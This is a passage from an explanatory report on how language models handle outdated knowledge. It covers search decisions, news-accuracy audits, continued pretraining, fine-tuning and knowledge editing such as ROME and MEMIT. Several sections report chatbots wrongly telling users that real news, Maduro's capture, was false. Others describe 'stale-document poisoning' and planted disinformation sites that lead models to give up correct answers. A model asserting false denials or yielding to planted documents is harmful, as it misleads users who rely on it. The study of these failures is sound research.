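Suppose a search costs 2 cents in computing and waiting time, and naming the wrong coach costs 30 cents. If a third of clubs have changed coach since the model's cutoff, relying on stored knowledge has an expected cost of 10 cents, so the system should search. Searching is worthwhile whenever the chance of an outdated answer is above about 7%. If the user is about to print the name on posters and a mistake would cost $500, searching is worthwhile even when that chance is 1 in 10,000.

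The rule gives bad results if the model has the wrong date. A model that uses April 2025, one month after its cutoff, as the current date would estimate only a 2.7% chance that Beck has left. It would then estimate the expected cost of an outdated answer at less than 1 cent and wouldn't search. Its confidence in "Beck" doesn't help it decide whether to search either. The fact's past rate of change and a probe trained to detect changed facts are better signals.

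The simple rule also assumes that a search always finds the right answer. If p is the chance that the stored answer is outdated, a more complete rule is to search if

[p × chance that search corrects an outdated answer − (1 − p) × chance that search spoils a right one] × cost of a wrong answer > cost of searching

Suppose search corrects 90% of outdated answers and makes 10% of correct ones wrong. For Northport's coach, the bracket is 0.30 − 0.07, or about 0.23, so a search is worth about 7 cents, which is still more than it costs. For the architect who designed the stadium in 1911, p is close to zero, so the bracket is negative. If the model already knows the architect's name, even a free search would make its answers worse.

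Current information can also come from a second model. *Dynamic Model Switching to Mitigate Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Pinninti, Kamila and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that pairs a large model lacking recent information with a smaller one trained further on recent text. A separate model chooses between them using the context and signs that the text may be out of date. The researchers tested the system on five datasets, including one they built from frequently updated Wikipedia and *Guardian* articles, and report a balance between precision and recall. The large model doesn't need continuous retraining, but the small one still needs updating.

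### Chatbots that denied Maduro's capture

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about the attack, and some denied it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and said the United States had not invaded Venezuela. Perplexity, a search service built on language models, replied that Maduro was still president as of late 2025 and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

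*Wired* called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because a model has no information about events after its training data ends. The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. *Wired* also warned readers that these products were likely to be out of date.

The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the real problem was ChatGPT's failure to search the first time, not its cutoff.

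AI companies don't disclose how their systems make this decision. Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the system therefore devoted fewer computing resources to the question, so the answer may have relied on old data.

The Tow Center argued that a company that advertises live search has sold a defective product if the product doesn't run a search when asked a straightforward question about current events. It also objected to expecting users to allow for the decision whether to search, which they can't see or control. The wording of the answers made the problem worse, since a user who had read accurate news could come away believing it was a hoax.

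*Wired*'s explanation is right for a model without search, but these products could search, and for them the Tow Center has the better argument. Its test is limited, though, because the Center repeated the question two days later, when there was much more news to find and OpenAI could have changed the search settings. Perplexity's explanation is more direct evidence that how a system handles a question can leave the model without current information.

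A search rule based only on how often facts change could also have failed here, because foreign armies rarely capture presidents. But the question was evidence that a capture had happened. Suppose a model puts the odds of such a capture at 1 to 1,000 before it reads the question, and people are 500 times as likely to ask about one if it has happened. The question then raises the odds to 1 to 2, or a chance of one in three. With a chance that high, the model should not answer from stored knowledge, let alone tell the user that the news is false.

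### Early tests and the EBU study

FreshQA, which Vu and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests language models on questions whose answers never change, change slowly or change quickly, and on questions that contain a false premise. Vu and colleagues also showed that adding search results to the prompt made a model's answers more accurate. RealTimeQA takes new questions from news quizzes every week. The best systems with retrieval scored roughly 60% on it in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024, according to *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

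Later audits tested the products people use and checked more than whether short answers were right. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists then judged 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

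The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. This widely quoted figure includes more than factual errors. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, which helps explain why its overall rate was 76%, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. The journalists' examples are real, but they worked for organisations with a stake in how AI products use their reporting.

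The 20% for inaccuracy includes outdated statements, fabrications and other mistakes. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide based on the same research, lists these separately and gives examples:

- **Outdated, despite a current source:** ChatGPT told a Finnish broadcaster that Francis was pope, although the page it cited reported his death and the election of Leo XIV.
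- **Outdated, from an old source:** Copilot said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It accurately repeated a Canadian news story from 2023, but Sweden had joined in 2024.
- **Fabricated:** ChatGPT cited a Wikipedia article on "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". Neither the article nor the policy exists.

DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports two more outdated answers from the German broadcaster's part of the study. One named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took office, and the other named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him. A more current search index might have prevented the mistake about NATO, but not the one about the pope, because in that case the model already had the right page.

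The assistants did worse on questions about changing events. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 47% of the answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants seem to be improving. When the BBC compared its own results with those from an earlier round of tests, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37%.

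### More searches and fewer refusals

Adding search can also make a chatbot repeat falsehoods it would otherwise decline to discuss. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports on an audit in which NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested whether chatbots repeat false claims circulating online. The Decoder reports that the share of answers containing false information rose from 18% to 35% between August 2024 and August 2025, while refusals fell from 31% to zero.

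The share of questions that the chatbots answered without repeating the falsehood also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions they answered, the share with false information rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than the doubling in the headline figure. Part of that increase may come from harder questions that the chatbots used to refuse. NewsGuard also blames websites set up to plant disinformation, which the chatbots then find when they search.

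Choosing a model's sources in advance can help it check facts. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study that gave models summaries of articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The best setup scored 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that weights every type of verdict equally, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. But the summaries may often have covered the same claims the models had to judge. A curated collection offers less help with claims that no fact-checker has examined.

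### Same-day news in February 2026

Suzgun's team at Stanford and elsewhere tested six chatbots with search switched on. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers used a language model to write multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports in six languages. The chatbots gave 12,600 answers to the 2,100 questions.

Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 90.4%. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. Without search, accuracy on the questions from the US and Canada fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. The models still got 51% to 61% right, helped by background knowledge and by having five options to choose from.

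Those options also raised the scores with search. In a separate one-day test, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70% when the models had to write their own answers.

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause.

| Cause of the error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Search found nothing sufficiently relevant | 38.8% |
| Search found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
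| The answer had the wrong format | 9.2% |
| The model overrode the evidence it had found | 8.2% |
| The model linked a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
| The model misread the right source | 3.3% |
| The model gave outdated information or confused dates | 1.8% |
| The model dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

The first two rows account for more than 70% of the errors. When search found the right source, the models almost always answered correctly. The categories are approximate, since all three language models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors.

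A chatbot's search query and the ranking of the results can lead it to the wrong page, as happened with a question in Hindi. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other five languages. BBC Hindi had reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. One chatbot found an English-language shipping site that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. It read the page correctly, but the page didn't contain the figure the question asked about. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site. The researchers sent all their questions from computers in the United States, which may have made English results more likely.

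Outdated information and confused dates caused only 27 errors, or about 0.2% of all answers. Suzgun and colleagues think this is an undercount, because some mistakes about dates were counted in the second row of the table. The test also made outdated answers unlikely, because the questions included the current date and many were about details that had no earlier answer for a model to have learned. "Who is the pope?" tests outdated knowledge better than a question about a crash that happened yesterday, because a model may have learned an answer that was once correct.

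The researchers also changed one fact in real news questions, for example by attributing a figure to the wrong organisation, and added "insufficient information" as a sixth option. Accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. GPT-5 did worst, accepting the false detail 64% of the time. A chatbot may include a user's mistake in its search and then look for pages that fit it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed 78% of the false details but chose the right option only 46% of the time. These questions were deliberately misleading, and most real ones are probably easier.

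### Full Fact's audits in 2026

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested models on claims that its reporters were about to check. In August 2026, it reported 39 major errors from the first five months of testing. Nearly all involved fake or mislabelled images and videos, such as an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window that several models identified as real. Few seem to result from outdated knowledge, though one possible case is Grok's statement that the mayor of New York was not Zohran Mamdani, who had taken office only in January.

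OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used their developer services instead of the products most people use. OpenAI added that some prompts had contained links to social media posts, not the images or videos themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. These objections matter when judging today's consumer apps, but other companies also build products on the developer services. The count of 39 errors does not show how often the models fail.

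Full Fact's later report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, deals more directly with outdated information. Its team asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on five criteria, including whether they were current. Many answers were accurate and reliable, but the models sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. These errors can do real harm if someone is asking about their rights or benefits. Asking every day can also reveal that a model is right one day and wrong the next, which a single test can't detect.

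### When an outdated document replaces a right answer

Some outdated pages are genuine, official and well written, so a system that looks only for reliable sources will accept them. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, studied what happens when a model that already knows the current answer reads such a page. From dated official sources, they collected 317 reversals, which are cases where an official source withdraws or replaces earlier guidance. Of these, 87 were in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the rules of online platforms. For example, doctors used to give beta-blockers routinely after certain heart attacks, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice.

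The researchers first tested 12 models on medicine without giving them any documents. The models correctly answered 88% to 100% of questions about reversals from long before their training, but only 61% to 90% of questions about recent ones. The recent questions may also have been harder in other ways.

The main measure is the poisoning rate:

right answers that become wrong after the model reads an outdated document ÷ all answers that were right without it

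Under neutral instructions, one outdated document turned 16 of 53 right answers in medicine wrong for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, a poisoning rate of 30%. For Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights, it turned 19 of 51 wrong, or 37%. In the other three subjects, the neutral rates were 15% to 17% for Llama and 29% to 44% for Qwen. These figures cover only two small models of the 12.

When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with what the models had learned in training, the rates in medicine rose to 66% and 75%. Larger models did no better. With similar instructions, the rate in medicine was 91% for Llama with 70 billion weights and 85% for Qwen with 72 billion. A company that wants its chatbot to rely on the company's own documents may well write such an instruction, and one old document among them can then be enough to cause a wrong answer.

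The researchers also ran a stress test on GPT-5.5, which answered 92% to 100% of the questions in each subject correctly without documents. In medicine, 74 of its 83 correct answers (89%) became wrong when it was given an outdated document. The rates were much lower in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform rules (2 of 15), though these samples are small. GPT-5.5 appears to have received the study's standard instruction to follow the document, so the 89% isn't comparable to the 30% and 37% under neutral instructions.

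Following documents is very useful when they are current. With an up-to-date document and the same instruction, the small Qwen model got 86 of the 87 medical questions right, compared with 51 without a document. With an outdated one, it kept only 12 of those 51 right answers. If we assume that an outdated document never corrects a wrong answer, retrieval has to find the current document at least 53% of the time to do better than stored knowledge:

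(51 − 12) ÷ (86 − 12) = 0.53

The more a model already knows, the better retrieval must be to improve its answers. If GPT-5.5's 83 right answers were out of 87, and it would have answered all 87 correctly with current documents, the same calculation gives a break-even point of about 95%. This applies only to questions like these, for which outdated guidance exists. Retrieval can help much more with news from after a model's cutoff, where the model has no correct stored answer to lose.

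The test documents were also simpler than real web pages. Under neutral instructions, each contained only a year and a one-line recommendation. A real page might include a notice that newer guidance has replaced it, and a search would usually return other pages to compare it with. The experiment therefore shows that models can give up correct knowledge easily, but it does not measure how often this happens in everyday use.

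### Telling a model when guidance expired

A document's date doesn't show how long its advice remained valid. A 2016 guideline may still apply in 2026, while one from last year may already have been withdrawn. To separate a document's date from its validity, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 cases in which guidance had been reversed and its expiry date was known. For each case, they showed every model the same old document twice. The two prompts were identical except that one set the question on a day when the guidance still applied and the other on a day after it had expired.

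The score is the share of old answers given while the guidance applied, minus the share given after the guidance expired. A model that always adapts to the date scores 100 points, and one that ignores the date scores 0.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry stated in a sentence | Expiry stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 12 | 100 | 100 |
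| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Even the large models hardly changed their answers when given only the dates. They switched almost every time if the prompt stated when the guidance stopped applying. The small models improved much less.

Stating the expiry date makes the task far easier because the model then only has to compare two dates. A further experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers used activation patching to copy the hidden state at the question's date from one prompt to the other, the large models' preferred answers changed accordingly. Some of the same parts of the models also helped them compare ordinary numbers with a threshold. The large models can therefore apply an expiry date, but someone still has to supply it.

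Asking a model whether a document is out of date is not a reliable safeguard. The small Llama model labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Nor did recognising outdated documents prevent wrong answers. When told to follow the document, the model got wrong 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without one.

### The newest document or the one that applies

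Another approach is to favour newer documents before the model reads anything. Ahmed's team tested this with a collection that had one current and two outdated documents for every question. A standard semantic search picked the document closest in meaning to the question. The date-aware version took the four closest and ranked them by

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text has explicit wording about replacement

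Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Suppose the collection covers 2006 to 2026. A 2016 guideline with a similarity of 0.9 and a recency of 0.5 scores 0.70. Its 2024 replacement has a similarity of only 0.8 but a recency of 0.9, so it scores 0.85 and ranks first. If someone has mistakenly dated the replacement 2006, its recency is 0 and its score drops to 0.40, so the old guideline ranks first.

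With correct dates, this ranking reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in law and medicine, for both GPT-4o and the small Qwen model. Three of the four reductions were statistically significant, but the poisoning rate was still 53% to 61%. Without dates, poisoning fell by 1 to 4 points in three of the four cases and rose slightly in the other. With wrong dates, the system never ranked the current document first.

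Always choosing the newest document would be simpler still, and it works well for questions such as who coaches Northport now. A club has one head coach at a time, so a reliable report from this month should normally outweigh one from last year. Even for these questions, the publication date can mislead, because a website may republish an old profile of Beck with today's date, or a new article may discuss a coach who has not yet signed.

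In law, the newest document is often the wrong one to use. If a lawyer asks about a hardship objection that a German tenant emailed in December 2024, a system that always ranks the newest text first will apply a rule allowing email that did not take effect until 1 January 2025. Old patient records and old software versions raise the same problem.

A better system would record when each rule starts and stops applying, and use it only if

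start date ≤ date the question is about < end date

For the German tenant, the old rule has an end date of 1 January 2025, so filtering for December 2024 keeps it and removes the new one. The system can then rank the remaining documents by relevance. It also has to work out which date the question is about, which is not always today.

The end dates are hard to keep correct. When a professional body publishes a guideline, it usually doesn't know when the guideline will be replaced, so someone has to add the end date later. This is manageable for statutes and software versions, which often have clear dates. Most web pages have none, so a system has to estimate whether the information still applies from the page's age, how quickly the subject changes and whether newer sources disagree. Preferring newer pages is a reasonable default in these cases if the answer gives the source's date and the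 system looks further when a mistake would be serious.

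## Updating the weights by further training or direct edits

A chatbot that finds Falk's name by searching still has Beck's name in its weights, and it may give Beck's name again when a search fails or it doesn't search. To change the stored answer, a developer can train a new model, continue training the existing one on newer text, or edit selected weights to change particular facts.

| | New model | Continued pretraining | Knowledge editing |
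|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Old and new text together | Newer text, usually with some old text | A list of facts with their new answers |
| Weights that change | All, from a random start | All, or small matrices added to them | Those in one or a few layers |
| Cost | Weeks or months on a huge number of chips for a leading model | As little as one machine for a small model | Seconds per fact for a small model |
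| Main risk | Familiar tasks may come out differently | The model may forget older knowledge | Other facts and general abilities may suffer |

Training a new model is the most thorough option. The model trains on old and new text together, so the new text can't overwrite what it learned earlier, although it may still give an older answer that appears more often in the text. The developer also has to repeat post-training and safety tests. If a company retrains every 24 months and takes four months to release each model, the released model's knowledge is between 4 and 28 months old, or 16 months on average.

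### Forgetting and replay

Continued pretraining trains an existing model further on newer text, using the same next-token objective. This takes far less computation than starting again because the model has already learned grammar, arithmetic and most of the facts it needs. But many facts share the same weights, so training that makes one answer more likely also slightly shifts others. The new text corrects those shifts only if it covers the same subjects. After many such steps, a model can lose much of what it had learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

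The usual remedy is replay, mixing old text into the new. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes it as simple, widely used and often effective. One of its examples is a Japanese model whose developers continued training Llama 2 on a mixture of Japanese and English text. Another survey, *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), reports that a small amount of replay kept losses on the original data close to negligible in models with 405 million and 10 billion weights. The researchers combined replay with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) that rises again when the new training begins.

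Replay can also follow a separate schedule for each example, as with flashcards. *When to Review* (2026) takes this approach because a model retains some examples after one repetition and quickly loses others.

### A decade of web pages, one month at a time

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested continued pretraining over a much longer period. They sorted Common Crawl pages into 114 monthly batches from May 2013 to July 2024. Each model trained heavily on the first batch, then an equal amount on each later batch in turn. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs about two years apart.

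Their main measure was perplexity, where lower is better, and they compared every model with one trained from scratch on all the months. Without replay, a model with 3 billion weights had about 1% lower perplexity than this reference model on pages from the month it had just trained on. On pages from earlier months, its perplexity was 8.5% higher because it had forgotten some of what it learned from them.

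The best general method used data from older months for half of each month's training and gradually lowered the peak learning rate over the years. Its perplexity matched the reference model's on older pages and was 1.6% higher on current ones. The series of retrained models did equally well on older pages but was 3.8% worse than the reference on current ones, since its newest model could be almost two years old. The series also needed 2.6 times as much computing.

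The amount of replay matters. If every month gets an equal share of the training, the newest month gets only 1% by the hundredth month. If the newest month always gets half, each of the 99 older months gets about 0.5%. The table shows how these two mixtures affected perplexity on four subjects, compared with the reference model and measured on test text from close to each model's own date.

| Subject | No replay | Half new, half old | Equal share for every month |
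|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions | +3.0% | −0.8% | −2.5% |
| NumPy documentation | +7.3% | +3.9% | +3.9% |
| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | +4.6% | +6.7% | +9.1% |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.2% | +3.3% | +12.6% |

Replay helped with mathematics and with NumPy, an older Python library for numerical work, because the early web crawls contain much of the useful text. It hurt performance on Stack Overflow, where the questions change quickly, and on PyTorch, a library for building AI models. PyTorch came out in 2016, and much of the replayed text was written before then. A developer updating a coding assistant may therefore want less old text than one updating a mathematics tutor.

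No method of continued training beat retraining on every test. On 22 general tasks, the last retrained model averaged 50.6% and the best model with continued training averaged 50.1%. Perplexity doesn't measure whether a model would correctly answer a question about a changed fact.

### Answers gained and answers lost

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued training six open models, each with 1 to 8 billion weights, on educational web pages from after each model's cutoff. The main runs used 6 billion tokens, equal to about 0.04% of Llama 3.1's original training text, and needed a single machine with eight chips. The researchers then scored the models' answers to questions drawn from daily news.

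The table shows what happened to the models' answers to true-or-false questions about events after the cutoff, as a percentage of all such questions.

| Model | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 25.3% | 13.1% | +12.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 20.6% | 15.6% | +5.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 18.1% | 13.2% | +4.9 |
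| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 21.5% | 16.7% | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0% | 14.2% | +1.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 10.7% | 11.8% | −1.1 |

Across all training settings, the models lost roughly six right answers for every ten they gained. Some of these changes are probably noise, because a model that doesn't know whether a statement is true may switch its guess after any training, which adds to both the gains and the losses. The net change is more informative, and it is small for most of the models.

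OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights gained even more, 16.7 points, on events from before its cutoff. Öncel and colleagues attribute such gains mainly to the training data. Between 60% and 70% of the pages came from web addresses that crawlers had visited before, so a new crawl already provides some replay of older data. But the model may also have become better at answering this kind of question, in which case part of its gain on recent events doesn't reflect new knowledge either.

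Each model's average over 13 standard tests of general ability stayed within one percentage point of its original score, although the OLMo 2 models lost more on common-sense questions. Most of the benefit came in the first third of the training. A set of lower-quality pages almost seven times as large helped only one of three models. The researchers recommend short, repeated runs on carefully chosen text.

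The models originally trained on the most text tended to learn the least. This is only a correlation among six models. Leading commercial models are trained on huge amounts of text, so if the pattern holds for them, a short update would teach them less than it taught OLMo 2.

Continued pretraining normally works on the base model, so the developer has to repeat post-training afterwards. Öncel and colleagues did this for two models, and both kept gains from the continued pretraining after they were trained on example responses. Training the models further on which of two responses people prefer increased the gains for OLMo 2 and slightly reduced them for Llama 3.1.

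The order of the new text may matter too. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) continued training Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, on dated records about people, with each person's recent records in chronological order. The model's accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%. It also needed fewer steps to learn later changes than a model trained on the same records in random order. The gain would probably be smaller with ordinary web pages, which are much messier than these records.

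### Teaching new facts by fine-tuning

A finished assistant already follows instructions, so developers can skip all this and fine-tune it on a list of questions with the new answers, but this can go wrong. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed why. They asked Google's PaLM 2 each question 170 times, using different prompts and some random sampling, and counted a fact as unknown to the model if the right answer never came up. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested them on other questions.

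The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Once they had learned them, they did worse on the test questions. A simple formula fitted the results well:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × known share − 8.3 × unknown share

The two shares are the fractions of the training set that the model has learned, one for facts it knew before training and one for facts it didn't. If half the training examples are known facts and half are unknown, the model's predicted accuracy is about 40.6% once it has learned all the known ones. Predicted accuracy falls to 36.4% once it has also learned all the unknown ones, slightly below what the formula predicts when both shares are zero.

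The model also got worse at questions it had previously answered reliably. After fine-tuning on unknown facts alone, it still answered 95.6% of these questions correctly if training stopped early, but only 55.8% if training continued until it had learned the whole set. Stopping early avoids most of the harm, but by then the model has learned few of the new facts. Removing unknown facts from the training examples also works and is useful in ordinary post-training, but it defeats the purpose of an update, which is to teach the model new facts.

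*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes later studies that help explain the effect. One found that when a fine-tuned model meets an unfamiliar question, it imitates the answers it learned for unfamiliar training examples. If those answers confidently gave a name, the model does too. Another found that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts. For example, after learning that Falk coaches Northport, a model might be more likely to name Falk when asked about other clubs.

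These results are compatible with the milder ones from continued pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues trained their model on the same short questions 50 times so that it would learn every unknown fact, whereas Öncel's team mostly trained once on varied pages. Web pages surround a new name with related information, and the crawl repeats a lot of older material.

### How ROME changes one fact

Knowledge editing is meant to limit the damage by changing only the weights most involved in a particular fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed one of the best-known methods, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), on GPT-2 XL in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

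"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used a form of activation patching to find which layer to edit. The model was first run on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it correctly completes with "Seattle". It was then run again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. If restoring one hidden state from the first run made "Seattle" likely again, that hidden state was important for recalling the fact.

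Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, the one in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Much of this effect came from the layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

The block has two weight matrices. The first converts the hidden state into a list of numbers called a key, and the second, W, converts the key into another list called a value. For the token at the end of "Northport", the key identifies the club and the value adds information about it, such as who coaches it. ROME changes W so that the same key produces a different value:

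Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- W is the original matrix and Ŵ is the edited one.
- k\* is Northport's key, averaged over short random texts that end with the club's name.
- Wk\* is the value that the key produces now, which leads to "Beck".
- v\* is the value that should replace it. The method searches for a value that makes "Falk" likely after "The head coach of Northport is" without changing what kind of thing the model takes Northport to be.
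- C summarises the keys of other subjects, estimated from Wikipedia text. It is large in directions that many subjects use. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- Λ is the required change in the value, scaled so that the edit has exactly the right size.
- The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row.

Real keys and values contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the first number in a value supports "Beck" and the second supports "Falk". Northport's key is (1, 1), its current value is (1, 0) and its new value should be (0, 1). The original matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Suppose also that other subjects' keys use the second direction more, so C has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

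1. Multiplying the key by C⁻¹ gives (1, 0.25), which shrinks the direction that other subjects use.
2. The required change in the value is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1).
3. The divisor is 1 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25, so Λ is (−0.8, 0.8).
4. The matrix to add has the rows (−0.8, −0.2) and (0.8, 0.2). Both are multiples of (1, 0.25), which is why this is a rank-one update.
5. With the edited matrix, Northport's key gives (0, 1), and the model answers "Falk".

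The edit also affects other clubs. If another club's key is (0, 1), its value changes from (0, 0) to (−0.2, 0.2), which slightly favours "Falk" as that club's coach too. C reduces the change in each component from 0.5 to 0.2 but doesn't eliminate it.

In the original tests, ROME produced the new answer for 99.8% of the facts. It uses a default layer based on average tracing results, such as layer 6 in the model GPT-J, rather than searching for the best layer each time. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) questions whether finding where a model recalls a fact shows where to edit it.

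### Many facts at once

The same team's next method, MEMIT, can change thousands of facts in one calculation. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes how it spreads each change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main mathematical difference is that ROME must fit the edited fact exactly, while MEMIT minimises the total squared error over the new facts and a sample of existing ones.

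After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time and answered reworded questions correctly 89.7% of the time. Its accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME, the model gave the new answer only 21.0% of the time. According to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), 10,000 MEMIT edits took about nine hours on GPT-J, or just over three seconds each.

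*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds stricter protection for existing facts. It allows only changes that leave the values for a chosen set of keys unchanged. In the Northport example, the other club's key is (0, 1). Adding the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0) still turns Northport's value into (0, 1), but the other club's value remains (0, 0).

In a real model, AlphaEdit takes keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and looks for directions in which these keys have almost no component, called the null space. It then projects every edit into this space, which takes one extra line of code in MEMIT.

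After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 98.9% of the edited facts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But the score on similar facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The mathematical guarantee covers only the sampled keys at the edited layers, so it doesn't protect everything the model has learned.

### Related facts that stay the same

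A change of coach affects other answers too. After the edit, the model should name Northport when asked which club Falk coaches, and it should give Falk's nationality when asked where Northport's coach comes from. Researchers use the term "portability" for this ability to carry a change over to related questions.

ROME's edits work in one direction, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. The edit changes what the model retrieves for the key "Northport". A question that begins with "Falk" produces a different key, so the model may still name Falk's previous club. A developer can add the reverse fact as another edit, but can't easily list every consequence of a change in advance. If Falk has also left a national team, that team's entry needs an edit too.

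*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that many studies have not tested portability. In its comparison of methods on single facts, complex events and related questions, a simple retrieval system beat every weight-editing method in every condition. Retrieval leaves the model's reasoning abilities intact, so the model can read about Falk's appointment and work out the consequences.

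### Why realistic tests give lower scores

Edits often look better in tests than they would in use. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collected 19,249 questions from ordinary question-answering tests and tried to correct the ones that models got wrong. On Llama 2, six editing methods succeeded an average of 38.5% of the time, compared with around 96% reported in earlier studies.

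Scores on the older question sets also fell when Yang and colleagues tested in a more realistic way, so the questions weren't the main reason. Editing studies had usually checked one token at a time and supplied the correct earlier tokens, which is help a chatbot doesn't get in ordinary use. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model starts with the wrong first name, such a test still puts "Wilhelm" in the context before checking the next word.

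The older tests also stopped the model once its answer was as long as the correct one. An edited model allowed to continue might repeat its answer over and over or contradict itself. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one model gave the expected "April 1st" but then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". In one comparison, letting the model finish its answer cut ROME's success rate from 78% to 56%.

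The table shows the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while WISE and GRACE add separate memory modules for the edits.

| Method | Usual test, one edit | Realistic test, one edit | Realistic test, after 1,000 edits in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 56% | 23% |
| ROME | 99% | 69% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 97% | 65% | 0% |
| WISE | 91% | 12% | 7% |
| GRACE | 100% | 2% | 2% |

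The editing method GRACE shows that protecting old knowledge isn't enough. It left unrelated answers unchanged even after 1,000 edits, but it rarely produced the new answers in a form users could rely on.

### The effect of repeated edits

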